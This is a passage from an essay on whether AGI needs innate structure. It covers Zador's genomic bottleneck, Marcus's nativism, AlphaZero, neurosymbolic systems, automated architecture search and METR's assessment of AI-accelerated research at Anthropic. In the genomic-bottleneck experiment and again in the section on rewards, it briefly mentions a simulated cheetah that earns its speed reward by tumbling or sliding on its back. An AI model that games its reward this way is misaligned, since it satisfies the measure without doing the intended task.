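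The neuroscientist Anthony Zador compares the genome with the wiring of the brain. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, assumes 10¹¹ neurons with a thousand connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a list of where every connection goes would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 460 terabytes, or roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. (The worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, has more than enough DNA for a complete list.)

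The human genome therefore can't contain a wiring diagram. Zador concludes that it contains rules for wiring, which can be far shorter than a full description of the wiring they produce. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Any brain structure that evolves has to be compressed to fit in the genome, a constraint he calls the "genomic bottleneck". The visual and auditory parts of the cortex have similar wiring, which suggests that evolution reuses a few general designs.

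DNA does nothing without a cell to read it, so a full description of a brain must include the cell. But yeast cells read DNA in much the same way and have no brains, so whatever is special about human minds has to come mostly from the DNA or from experience.

The 750-megabyte limit means that the innate part of the mind is no bigger than many programs people have written. It doesn't refute nativism, since it leaves plenty of room for six core systems or a much longer list.

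### Squeezing a network through a small genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), Zador and three colleagues tested whether a short set of wiring rules could give a network useful abilities from the start. They used two networks. The larger one did a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The smaller one, which played the part of the genome, took the labels of any two neurons in the larger network and calculated how strongly to connect them.

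1. Train the large network briefly on the task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large one's connection strengths as closely as it can.
3. Use the small network to generate a new large network.
4. Train the new network briefly on the task and go back to step 2.

After 500 rounds, a small network with 1,973 adjustable numbers could generate the large network, which has 636,010. The generated network recognised 94% of digits before any further training. A network with random connections recognises about 10% at first and 98% after ordinary training. On a harder set of colour photographs, a network compressed 92-fold started at 76% accuracy, compared with 89% for a fully trained one.

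Shuvaev and colleagues also expected these networks to learn faster, but on the photographs they didn't. The networks started out more accurate, then improved at the same rate as a random network that had reached the same accuracy. The better start did not produce the fast learning that nativists want to explain.

Compression helped more with a simulated cheetah that had to run as fast as possible. Ordinary training often produced odd solutions, such as tumbling on its head or gliding on its back. The networks that had passed through the bottleneck made the cheetah run normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) later tested a different type of network and also found that much more compressible weights could perform equally well on both tasks.

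### Why a short description can be hard to find

The 1,973 numbers in the digit experiment came from hundreds of rounds of training, and a person probably couldn't have worked them out any other way. So the fact that a design is small is poor evidence that people can produce it by hand.

A contributor to a LessWrong forum discussion of *mechanisms too simple for humans to design* points out that if a useful design takes 100 bits to specify, someone trying random designs will need about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. A computer testing a billion billion designs a second would take about 40,000 years. One hundred bits can store about a dozen letters of ordinary text, and the genome holds 60 million times as much.

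But that calculation assumes that the searcher learns nothing from a wrong guess. Suppose she learns after each attempt how many of the 100 bits are correct. She can then change one bit at a time, keep each change that helps, and finish in about 100 attempts. So search time depends much more on whether partial successes are visible than on the design's length. The sceptic's argument was strongest if core systems work only in combination, because researchers would then not see partial successes.

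One of Zador's examples of a simple rule is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. The instruction fits in a sentence, but carrying it out takes an enormous amount of computation.

Engineers can't copy innate structure from human DNA either. *The Genomic Code* (2024) describes the genome as a compressed model that generates an organism. In this model, genes affect one another through a network of connections of different strengths, which mutation and selection set over many generations. No stretch of DNA specifies what an object is, so engineers can't read the design from the sequence.

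On the other hand, AGI may not need everything that evolution built in. Animals have innate abilities partly because learning is dangerous. Shuvaev and colleagues model this with the formula

p(t + 1) = p(t) × [1 − α(1 − c(t))]

where *p* is the probability that an animal is still alive, *c* is how often it gets a task right and α is how dangerous mistakes are. If α is 0.1, an animal that gets the task right 94% of the time has a 99.4% chance of surviving the next step, and one that gets it right 10% of the time has a 91% chance. Over many steps and generations, the animals with innate ability take over, even if the others could have learned the task perfectly well. Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which can't afford to learn by falling. A robot can fall thousands of times in a simulation, so some of what is innate in animals may be there for reasons that don't apply to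 machines.

Zador thinks that AGI will need a design like the brain's, because what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where he works, GPT-3 lacked a genome and the millions of years of evolution behind it. Still, he infers that language and reasoning may be fairly easy to add once a machine has the abilities of a mouse, because mammals had the basic plan of the neocortex 100 million years ago, while modern humans are only a few hundred thousand years old. Language models have since become fluent and solved hard mathematical problems without first acquiring a mouse's abilities, which suggests that machines needn't acquire abilities in the order that evolution produced them.

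### Four ways to add a bias

*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) gives a small example of a missing bias. A network has to copy binary numbers, but all its training examples are even, so they end in 0. From a few such examples, people conclude that the output is always the same as the input. A multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of network, copies new even numbers correctly but turns 0011 into 0010 and 1111 into 1110. It keeps producing 0 as the last digit because that digit was 0 in every example, and nothing in its design makes it treat the last position like the others.

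An engineer could give the network the missing structure in several ways. She could change its architecture so that every position uses the same connection strengths. She could first train it on many other tasks in which one rule applies to every position. If the network can choose its own examples, she could reward it for trying unfamiliar ones, and it would soon try an odd number. Or she could connect it to an ordinary program that copies strings. Researchers have used all these methods on larger problems.

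In 1989 LeCun compared several network architectures on 480 small images of handwritten digits. A network with a single fully connected layer between input and output got 87% of the test images right. Another with two convolutional layers, which reused the same pattern detectors across the image, got 98.4% with about a third as many adjustable weights. LeCun concluded that networks generalise better when designers build in more knowledge of the task, and Marcus often quotes this against LeCun's later views.

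Attention, the central part of the transformer, is another such bias. When a network processes a word, attention lets it calculate which other words matter and draw on them, however far away they are. Vaswani and seven colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the transformer scored 28.4 on a measure of overlap with human translations, more than two points above the best earlier systems. A programmer can write either convolution or attention in a page of code, and neither contains a theory of objects or a grammar.

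**Training data.** A network can also get its bias from earlier tasks. Shuvaev and colleagues trained an ordinary network first on the colour photographs and then on pictures of house numbers. It learned as much in about one pass through the house numbers as an untrained network learned in twenty.

Some researchers choose the earlier tasks to instil a particular bias. They use meta-learning, in which an outer learning process shapes how an inner learner learns. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages. The meanings of the words changed from one language to the next, so the network could succeed only by learning how to combine new words. On a benchmark of commands such as "jump twice", its error rate was then below 1% when it had to use familiar words in new combinations.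 Lake and Baroni's choice of examples had given the network one of the abilities on Marcus's list, operations over variables, but it still failed when the correct answer was longer than any in its training.

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) started from an explicit theory of which linguistic patterns are likely. They used it to generate many artificial languages and trained a network to learn each one quickly. The network could then learn new patterns from a few examples, roughly as well as a model that used the theory directly. It could also learn from ordinary English, which models of that kind struggle to do. Training therefore gave the network something close to what a nativist about language would want, without anyone wiring the theory into it.

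The gains at larger scales have been modest so far. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter language model first on a formal language with nested dependencies and then on natural text. It needed a third less natural text to reach the same loss as a model trained without the formal language. This is equivalent to having one and a half times as much data, whereas the data gap between language models and children is at least several thousandfold.

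**Rewards.** Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into two systems, according to Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*. A learning subsystem starts out much like an untrained network, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem sets the goals and rewards that train it. Newborn chicks fit this picture, since their drive to attach is innate but each chick has to learn what the object of its attachment looks like. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone also said the brain's "secret sauce" is its reward functions rather than its architecture.

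Innate drives can make a large difference in machines. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders and avoid a rolling skull before earning any points, so a program that tries random moves rarely earns any. Burda and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave a program extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. This raised its average score from about 2,500 to about 8,200, compared with about 4,800 for people.

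Curiosity of this kind is easy to write as code, but many human drives are not. A program that rewards a machine for social approval, for example, has to recognise approval before the machine has learned anything about people. A crude substitute may produce the wrong behaviour, as with the simulated cheetah that earned its reward for speed by sliding along on its back. If evolution gave us mostly drives, the missing code may be short, but researchers could still take a long time to get it right.

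### What DeepMind's programmers built into AlphaZero

The fourth method combines a network with explicit search or other symbolic procedures. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without records of human games. AlphaZero soon did the same for chess and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero had started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate.

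Marcus argues that DeepMind's Go program did not start from a blank slate. He points out that its programmers gave it the rules, a representation of the board, and convolution. They also wrote in the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, and left this out of the chess version, where it would have been false. Above all, they built in Monte Carlo tree search, so the network learned to judge positions but did not have to learn to search. To choose a move, the program follows possible sequences of moves and replies, using the network to decide which ones to explore, and keeps statistics on how well each turns out.

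DeepMind measured how much the search contributed. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185. The same network without search scored 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. A gap of more than 2,000 points means that the network without search would almost never beat the full system.

Marcus also compares these programs with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had no rules, no special representation of the games and no tree search. He suspects that DeepMind tried that system on Go, failed and didn't report the failure, though he offers no evidence for this. He thinks the later programs did better partly because they had more innate structure, and that they therefore support nativism about machines.

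Some of that structure turned out to be unnecessary. Within two years DeepMind had built MuZero, which matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi although nobody had programmed the rules into its search. It learned to predict the consequences of moves instead. It also set new records on the Atari games. Marcus had expected that a system for both kinds of game would need more innate machinery than either AlphaZero or the Atari system had. MuZero kept the tree search and so needed more than the Atari system, but it needed less built-in knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero.

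Even search can be partly replaced. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer on 10 million games, and it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people online. But they had labelled the positions with the judgements of Stockfish, a chess program that does search, so the network got the benefit of search from its training data.

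If Marcus is right that AlphaZero needed its built-in structure, AlphaZero is evidence that people can supply such structure. The paper on AlphaGo Zero had seventeen authors, and the whole project took a few years. This counts against sceptics who cite Marcus on the importance of innate structure and then assume that building it must take decades.

The case has limits, though, because DeepMind's team assembled parts that already existed. Convolution dates from the 1980s, and as Marcus notes, virtually every Go program of the previous decade had used Monte Carlo tree search. The team also knew exactly what winning meant and could measure every small improvement. The result was also narrow. AlphaZero couldn't play on a board of another size without retraining, or lose on purpose, both of which a person can do easily. Marcus suspects that each kind of task will have its own innate requirements,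 such as operations on grammatical trees for language and an understanding of other minds for diplomacy. If so, people would have to repeat DeepMind's work many times, and then make the parts work together.

### Symbolic tools for blocks and puzzles

Many researchers want to combine neural networks with symbolic procedures in areas less tidy than board games. A 2026 study by Duggan, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz at Tufts University compared one such neurosymbolic system with robot-control networks that turn images and instructions into actions. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack from one place to another, one piece at a time, without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. Marcus reports the results in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*.

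| System | Three blocks | Four blocks, not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Network joined to a symbolic planner | 95% | 78% |
| Best robot-control network | 34% | Failed |

The neurosymbolic system also used nearly 100 times less energy. These results are impressive, but the four-block test measures how reliably a system moves the blocks as well as whether it understands the puzzle. Three blocks take at least 7 moves and four take at least 15. Suppose a system understands the puzzle but has the same chance of dropping a block on each move. If it completes 34% of the three-block puzzles, it should complete about 0.34^(15/7), or 10%, of the four-block ones. So even a network that had grasped the rule would have failed most of the time. By the same calculation, the neurosymbolic system should have completed about 90%, and it completed 78%.

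Marcus concedes that the researchers built their system for this purpose, and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each situation requires. The planner suits the Tower of Hanoi because the puzzle, unlike a kitchen, has a few exact rules.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a system that attempts ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network. It searches for a short program that turns each example input grid into the matching output grid. It scores programs on both their errors and their complexity, so a simple rule with no exceptions scores better than a long list of special cases. It then makes small changes to the best programs and tries again. To help choose which programs to try, it uses pattern-matchers that the developers wrote by hand, based on core knowledge such as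 movement and counting.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that had won the competition in 2025 with a score of 24%. The combined system scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, so the symbolic part probably contributed something that the network lacked.

Two people, with help from Claude models, wrote down enough core knowledge to solve about one puzzle in eight extremely cheaply. But Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 37.6% on the same version of the test, though nobody had designed it around core knowledge. AlexNot's hand-written structure made it efficient, but not better than systems that had learned from much more data. Case and Danger say they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

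### Whether coding agents are neurosymbolic

Claude Code is Marcus's main evidence that the industry has quietly adopted his approach. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published a key to the tool's source code, and programmers recovered over 512,000 lines, according to *Inside Claude Code*. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus singles out one file of 3,167 lines, much of it nested if-then rules with 486 branch points. He says Claude Code is better than its predecessors because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. In World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, he extends the claim to harnesses in general, which he calls "really symbolic AI".

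Claude Code combines a neural network with symbolic procedures. When it runs a program to check its work, it gets an exact result that the language model might have got wrong. But the number of lines in the leaked code shows little about where its ability comes from. The code belongs to a command-line interface, and any large piece of software, such as a word processor, contains thousands of if-then rules for handling files, permissions and errors.

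A reader of Marcus's post points out that OpenAI had already surrounded GPT-3 with simple string matching to catch unwanted text. If any language model with conventional software around it counts as neurosymbolic, then GPT-3 was neurosymbolic, and the label can't explain why Claude Code is so much better.

Separating the two contributions would require running new and old models in the same harness, and the same model in different harnesses. ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra come close to this. A harness with better memory raised Astra's score by 36 points, and Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 55 points on the same harness. Both effects are large, so Marcus is right that the software around a model matters. If he means that the model matters little, he is wrong, at least in this case. The sources he cites include no similar comparison for the leaked version of Claude Code.

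His claim also poses a problem for sceptics about AGI. If loops, conditionals and code interpreters are the symbolic structure that networks were missing, then ordinary programmers supplied it within a few years, using decades-old techniques. But if the missing structure is something deeper, the success of Claude Code doesn't show that anyone has begun to supply it.

### Whether Marcus's 2020 programme would have led to AGI

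Marcus's 2020 paper proposed four lines of work:

- hybrid systems that combine learning with symbolic operations
- large stores of abstract and causal knowledge in a form that machines can use
- methods of reasoning with that knowledge
- cognitive models, meaning internal records of what is in the world and how it is changing

He illustrated the last of these with GPT-2. In the prompt, someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not collected them, and the model had to finish a sentence about where the clothes were. It continued with "at my mom's house". A place was the right kind of answer, but the model had not kept track of the clothes.

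On 27 May 2026 Marcus wrote on X that if the field had done everything the paper proposed, "we might actually have reached AGI by now". He thought the field had moved a long way towards hybrid systems in the previous three years but had made little progress on the other three proposals, which he blamed on an excessive commitment to scaling. He thought AGI might be achievable in the next decade if those three got more attention.

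The paper aimed only at what Marcus called robust AI, which can apply its knowledge as systematically and reliably as an ordinary adult. He described this as a less ambitious goal than AGI, and completing the programme would, on his account, have been a step towards AGI. He would need a further reason to think that AGI would have followed by 2026.

The programme also consists mainly of goals. "Develop reasoning that works with incomplete information" describes a research problem, and six more years of funding might not have solved it. It also isn't clear that the field neglected these goals as much as he says. Reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and researchers have put a lot of effort into world models, though these generally learn from data instead of storing explicit facts.

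If Marcus is right, a determined effort could have found and built the missing structure in about six years, and funding decisions caused the delay. That would contradict the premise that discovery must take decades. Someone who shares his nativism and his confidence in the 2020 programme should expect AGI soon after funding shifts to it, and his own estimate of a decade reflects that.

### The record of Cyc

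The second item in the programme dates back at least to 1984, when the computer scientist Doug Lenat began Cyc, a project to write common sense down in a formal language. His staff entered facts and rules, for example that people stay dead once they have died and that a person can't be in two places at once. Lenat hoped that after about a decade Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. By the time he died in 2023, the project had taken about two thousand person-years of work and accumulated tens of millions of statements. Cyc had found some commercial and government uses, but it had never started to learn on its own as he had hoped, and language models had become better at answering everyday questions.

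The main difficulty was that common sense kept requiring more rules, because most everyday generalisations have exceptions that depend on context. The rule that people in a room can see one another fails in the dark, or if one of them is under the bed. Each added exception made Cyc better at the cases its staff had thought of. A person who had never thought about someone being under the bed would still get that case right, but Cyc's staff had no way to write down the ability that makes this possible.

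Cyc tested only part of what Marcus wants, because it had no neural network to connect its symbols to pictures or to predict which of its millions of rules were relevant. He and Lenat argued in 2023 that Cyc and language models could make up for each other's weaknesses. A language model can also write rules much faster than a person, though somebody would have to check them.

Still, Cyc's staff tried to supply the content of common sense themselves, while convolution, attention, tree search and the reward for curiosity are short and leave the content to learning, like the wiring rules that Zador thinks evolution discovered. Robust common sense may contain far more than anyone can list, but it wouldn't fit in a genome of 750 megabytes either, so most of what an adult knows about beds and dark rooms must be learned. People have a good record of adding compact biases once they know which ones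 to add, so a sceptic who expects the search to take decades has to argue that the missing ones are unusually hard to identify.

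## AI systems that search for structure themselves

The sceptic's no-machine-help premise is that AI systems will do little to shorten the search for missing structure. But evolution found core knowledge without a researcher to guide it, so perhaps an artificial search could too. Marcus objects to calling evolution a form of learning, because "learning" would then cover every kind of change over time, including the formation of rocks. He describes evolution, "whether through natural selection or simulated artificial techniques", as a way of building machinery with prior knowledge embedded in it.

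A sceptic who accepts this description must allow that the requirement premise could be true of AGI even if nobody works out what the required structure is. Suppose a company runs an artificial search that produces a network which, before it receives any data about hidden objects, already predicts that they persist. By Marcus's definition that prediction is innate, because the network did not learn it. Marcus wrote in 2018 that he knew of no systematic search for the kinds of innate knowledge that help most across many problems. Researchers have since run several searches that do part of this.

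### A search with a learner inside it

These searches have two loops, one inside the other.

1. An outer search proposes a design for a learner, such as a network architecture or a rule for adjusting connections.
2. In an inner run, a learner with that design trains on a task.
3. The researchers' program scores the trained learner, ideally on examples it has not seen.
4. The outer search uses the scores to choose which designs to keep and what to propose next.

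The quantity to minimise is

score(φ) = average over tasks of the loss on new examples, after a learner with design φ has trained on each task

For the learner, everything in φ is innate and everything it picks up during the inner run is learned. Architecture search and most meta-learning fit this scheme, as does the experiment in which Zador and his colleagues compressed a network into a small artificial genome.

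Whether the scheme favours nativism or empiricism depends on the tasks and the length of the inner runs. If all the tasks involve solid objects, a design that already represents solid objects will learn them faster and score better. If the tasks have little in common, a good general-purpose learning rule will do best. Enough data swamps any prior of fixed strength, so if every candidate gets abundant data, good and poor priors will score almost the same. A search for something like core knowledge therefore needs short inner runs.

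### What the searches have found

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google ran one of the best-known early searches for neural network designs in 2016. One network described other networks layer by layer and received a reward based on how accurately each of them classified small photographs after brief training. The search trained 12,800 networks, on 800 graphics processors at once. After further tuning, the best design got 3.65% of the test images wrong, about the same as the best networks designed by people.

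Within two years Zoph, Le and three colleagues had cut the computation needed about a thousandfold by letting candidates share connection strengths instead of training each one from scratch. A single processor could then finish a search in under a day. But in 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking designs at random from the same set of possibilities worked about as well as this faster search. Much of the credit therefore belongs to the people who chose that set.

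Searches have also improved the transformer. In 2021 David So and colleagues at Google started from an ordinary transformer and let an evolutionary search rewrite its low-level operations, scoring each variant on language modelling. Two simple changes accounted for most of the improvement. One squared the output of a standard function, and the other added small convolutions to the attention mechanism, which gave it a bias towards nearby words. At 500 million parameters, the new design matched the original's performance with about a quarter of the training compute. The search had tested much smaller models, so the improvements held through at least one large increase in scale.

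AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues published in 2020, started with empty programs and built them up from about 65 mathematical operations, most of them familiar from school. The search mutated the better programs and discarded the oldest ones. It rediscovered a two-layer neural network and the standard method of training one by following the slope of its error. It then found refinements that human researchers had also invented, including adding noise to the inputs and averaging the weights. On simple image-classification tasks, the best program was right about 84% of the time, compared with 82% for a conventional two-layer network.

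That is a long way from modern AI. Real and colleagues reported that good algorithms could be as rare as one in a trillion candidates in the search space, even for tasks much easier than recognising a photograph. The search still succeeded because a slightly better program got a slightly better score and could serve as the starting point for the next one.

The strongest result so far is in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the hand-written learning rule with a second network. This network took in an agent's recent actions, predictions and rewards, and produced targets for the agent to adjust towards. The researchers ran many agents on 57 Atari games and changed the second network to increase the reward the agents earned.

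The resulting rule beat every existing one on those games, including MuZero's. It also did well on games that the search had not used. On NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, it would have come third in a 2021 competition, without any of the specialised help that entrants had used. A version discovered on 103 environments did even better on unfamiliar ones, so searching across more varied environments produced a more general rule.

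The agent made some predictions whose meaning people hadn't specified in advance. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions tended to spike before important events such as large rewards. The search had therefore found something useful for the agent to represent without anyone having to describe it first. In Marcus's terms, however, the search mainly changed the innate algorithm, *a*. It didn't produce a theory of agents or solid objects, and people still had to supply the games and their rewards.

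Marcus had already argued that if a small set of innate machinery is enough for one category of task, we can conclude only that it may work for similar tasks, and less reliably the more they differ from the original ones. Success on NetHack widens the category, but all the tests were still games with a reward.

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, uses language models to propose the changes. It keeps a collection of scored programs and prompts a version of Gemini to improve on some of the better ones. An automatic test then scores the new program. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It also made a calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. That saving is tiny compared with the decades in the sceptic's forecast, but it means a language model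 helped to speed up the training of its successors.

In July 2025, a group based mainly in Shanghai made a much bolder claim in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. Their system, ASI-Arch, used language models to propose architectures, write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. After 1,773 experiments and 20,000 hours of processor time, it had produced 106 designs that the researchers called state of the art for a variant of attention that needs less computation.

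Many researchers thought the title absurd. The models had at most a few hundred million parameters, and the best designs beat strong existing ones by only about a percentage point on average. Selection could also explain some of that lead. If 1,773 designs were equally good and chance typically moved each score by half a point, the luckiest would look about 1.7 points better than average. The group retrained its best designs at a larger size, which removes part of this effect, but such small gains don't show a breakthrough on the scale of AlphaGo. By the system's own count, about half of the ideas in its best designs came from published human research, and fewer than a tenth were original.

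### What it would cost to repeat evolution

If an outer search tests *N* designs and each inner run takes *C* operations, the search takes *N* × *C* operations in total. Testing thousands of candidates is feasible when each is a small image classifier. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and no company could repeat that thousands of times.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated the cost of the most extreme search in a 2020 report on AI forecasting. She asked how much computation it would take to rerun evolution from the first animals with neurons. Most animals at any given time have been tiny, like nematode worms. In round numbers, the calculation is

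10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations a second in each nervous system × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations

The estimate of 10⁴¹ operations is 200 trillion times the computation used in the largest training run of 2025. If the computation in the largest run grew fourfold every year, it would take about 24 years to reach 10⁴¹, though such growth surely can't continue indefinitely. Cotra gave this estimate only 10% of the weight in her overall forecast.

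A deliberate search could require far less computation than natural selection did. Natural selection favors reproduction, and most of the computation in the estimate took place in the nervous systems of worms that were under little pressure to become intelligent. Engineers can select for intelligence directly, abandon bad designs early, and start with the transformer instead of a single nerve cell. A program like DeepMind's can also calculate how to adjust every number in a learning rule, while natural selection gets little more information from each animal than whether it left descendants.

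DeepMind's search for that rule used about 1,000 processor cores for 64 hours, or at most 1.5 × 10²² operations, which is roughly seven billion billion times fewer than Cotra's figure. The search found only one component, though, and it started with networks and games that people had already designed.

The 10⁴¹ figure may also be too low. It covers the animals' nervous systems but not the physics of their environment, which a simulation has to calculate or leave out. George, who doubts that intelligence could evolve without built-in assumptions, adds that evolution needed many fortunate events as well as millions of years. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a related worry in 2012, that rerunning evolution might not produce intelligence. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so our history would look the same to us even if intelligence evolves on only one suitable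 planet in a billion.

These are strong objections to a blind search from scratch, but AI researchers don't need to run one. George himself recommends learning from what evolution produced. The practical question is how much automated search can add to what people already know, and language models have made it much easier to combine the two.

### Language models as AI researchers

An architecture search can change only what its programmers made changeable. A language-model agent can read papers, suggest experiments, write code and decide what to try next, so in principle it can also change the search itself.

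Such agents are better at some parts of research than at others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. Later figures from the company suggest that Claude is becoming capable of more of the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Work can count as led by Claude even if people supervise it, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. Claude's share may also account for less than a quarter of the value, since the remaining tasks may include the ones that everything else depends on.

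In November, METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

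METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, a number METR called very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

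Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, where those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that AI progress would go about 1.75 times as fast if AI were as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. If the same relationship held at higher speeds, a true twelvefold gain would make progress about 2.7 times as fast.

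Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could get done. His inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs than people do, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

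METR's assessment also has weaknesses. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish interprets METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

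Other work by METR supports this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues base the title's claim on tests of public models and add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

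So a version of the no-machine-help premise that denies AI any substantial role in AI research is probably false already. The sceptic can still say that the search for missing structure is a different kind of research. Suppose it would take people 30 years unaided, and AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast. The new total is

30 × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) years

If 80% of a 30-year search is writing code and running experiments, and AI makes that part ten times as fast, the search takes 8.4 years. If that part is only 20% of the work, and the rest is waiting for somebody to have the right idea, the search takes 24.6 years. We can't tell which case is closer to the truth from a twofold speed-up on Anthropic's benchmarks.

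### When help with research feeds on itself

The calculation also treats AI's help as fixed, but better AI might do better research and so produce still better AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill discussed a new paper that models how AI may speed up AI research and whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

In a simple model, ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of AI's capability requires *k* times as much research as the last. But each doubling also makes research *s* times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes *k*/*s* times as long as the previous one.

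If *k* is 1.5 and *s* is 1.2, each doubling takes 25% longer than the one before, so progress slows down even though AI is helping throughout. If *s* is 2 instead, each doubling takes 25% less time than the one before. If the first doubling then takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, so in practice something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips, would have to end the acceleration.

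A doubling of speed at one company is compatible with both cases, so we can't use it to determine which one we are in. METR saw no strong evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it wasn't confident in this conclusion. A large *k* would favour the sceptic. If the missing structure consists of many parts that work only in combination, improving existing language models might do little to bring the next part within reach.

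### The part that people still supply

Every search described above depended on people to decide what it could vary.

| Search | What people fixed | What the search could change |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | Layered networks with a standard training method | The size, number and connections of the layers |
| AutoML-Zero | About 65 operations and a three-part program | Every instruction in the program |
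| DeepMind's learning rule | The agent's network, the games and the rewards | The targets that the agent learns from |
| AlphaEvolve | The problem, a starting program and a test | Selected parts of the program |
| ASI-Arch | A cheaper kind of attention and small models | The code for the architecture |

If the missing structure lies outside the right-hand column, the search cannot find it. Adding more possibilities to that column makes the search harder. In AutoML-Zero, for example, only one algorithm in a trillion was good. So the less people know beforehand, the more computation they need.

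Language models ease this trade-off because they can search a very large space of programs by proposing sensible changes, without testing a trillion bad ones. They learn to do this from human writing, though, so they may tend to propose the kinds of ideas that people have already had, as ASI-Arch's accounting suggests. This would be a serious limitation if the structure of infant minds were unlike anything in the research literature, but less serious if most of the pieces have already been published and nobody has combined them properly.

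### When a small experiment rejects a good idea

Because large training runs are expensive, researchers usually search by testing small models, hoping that the best designs will also be best at full size. This worked for So and colleagues' transformer, but some useful structures would fail a small-scale test. Suppose one learner's loss is 1/n^0.1 and another's is 4/n^0.2, where *n* is the number of training examples. The second learner improves faster, but its loss is higher until *n* reaches about one million, so a test with fewer examples would favor the first.

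| Training examples | First learner's loss | Second learner's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 100 million | 0.16 | 0.10 |

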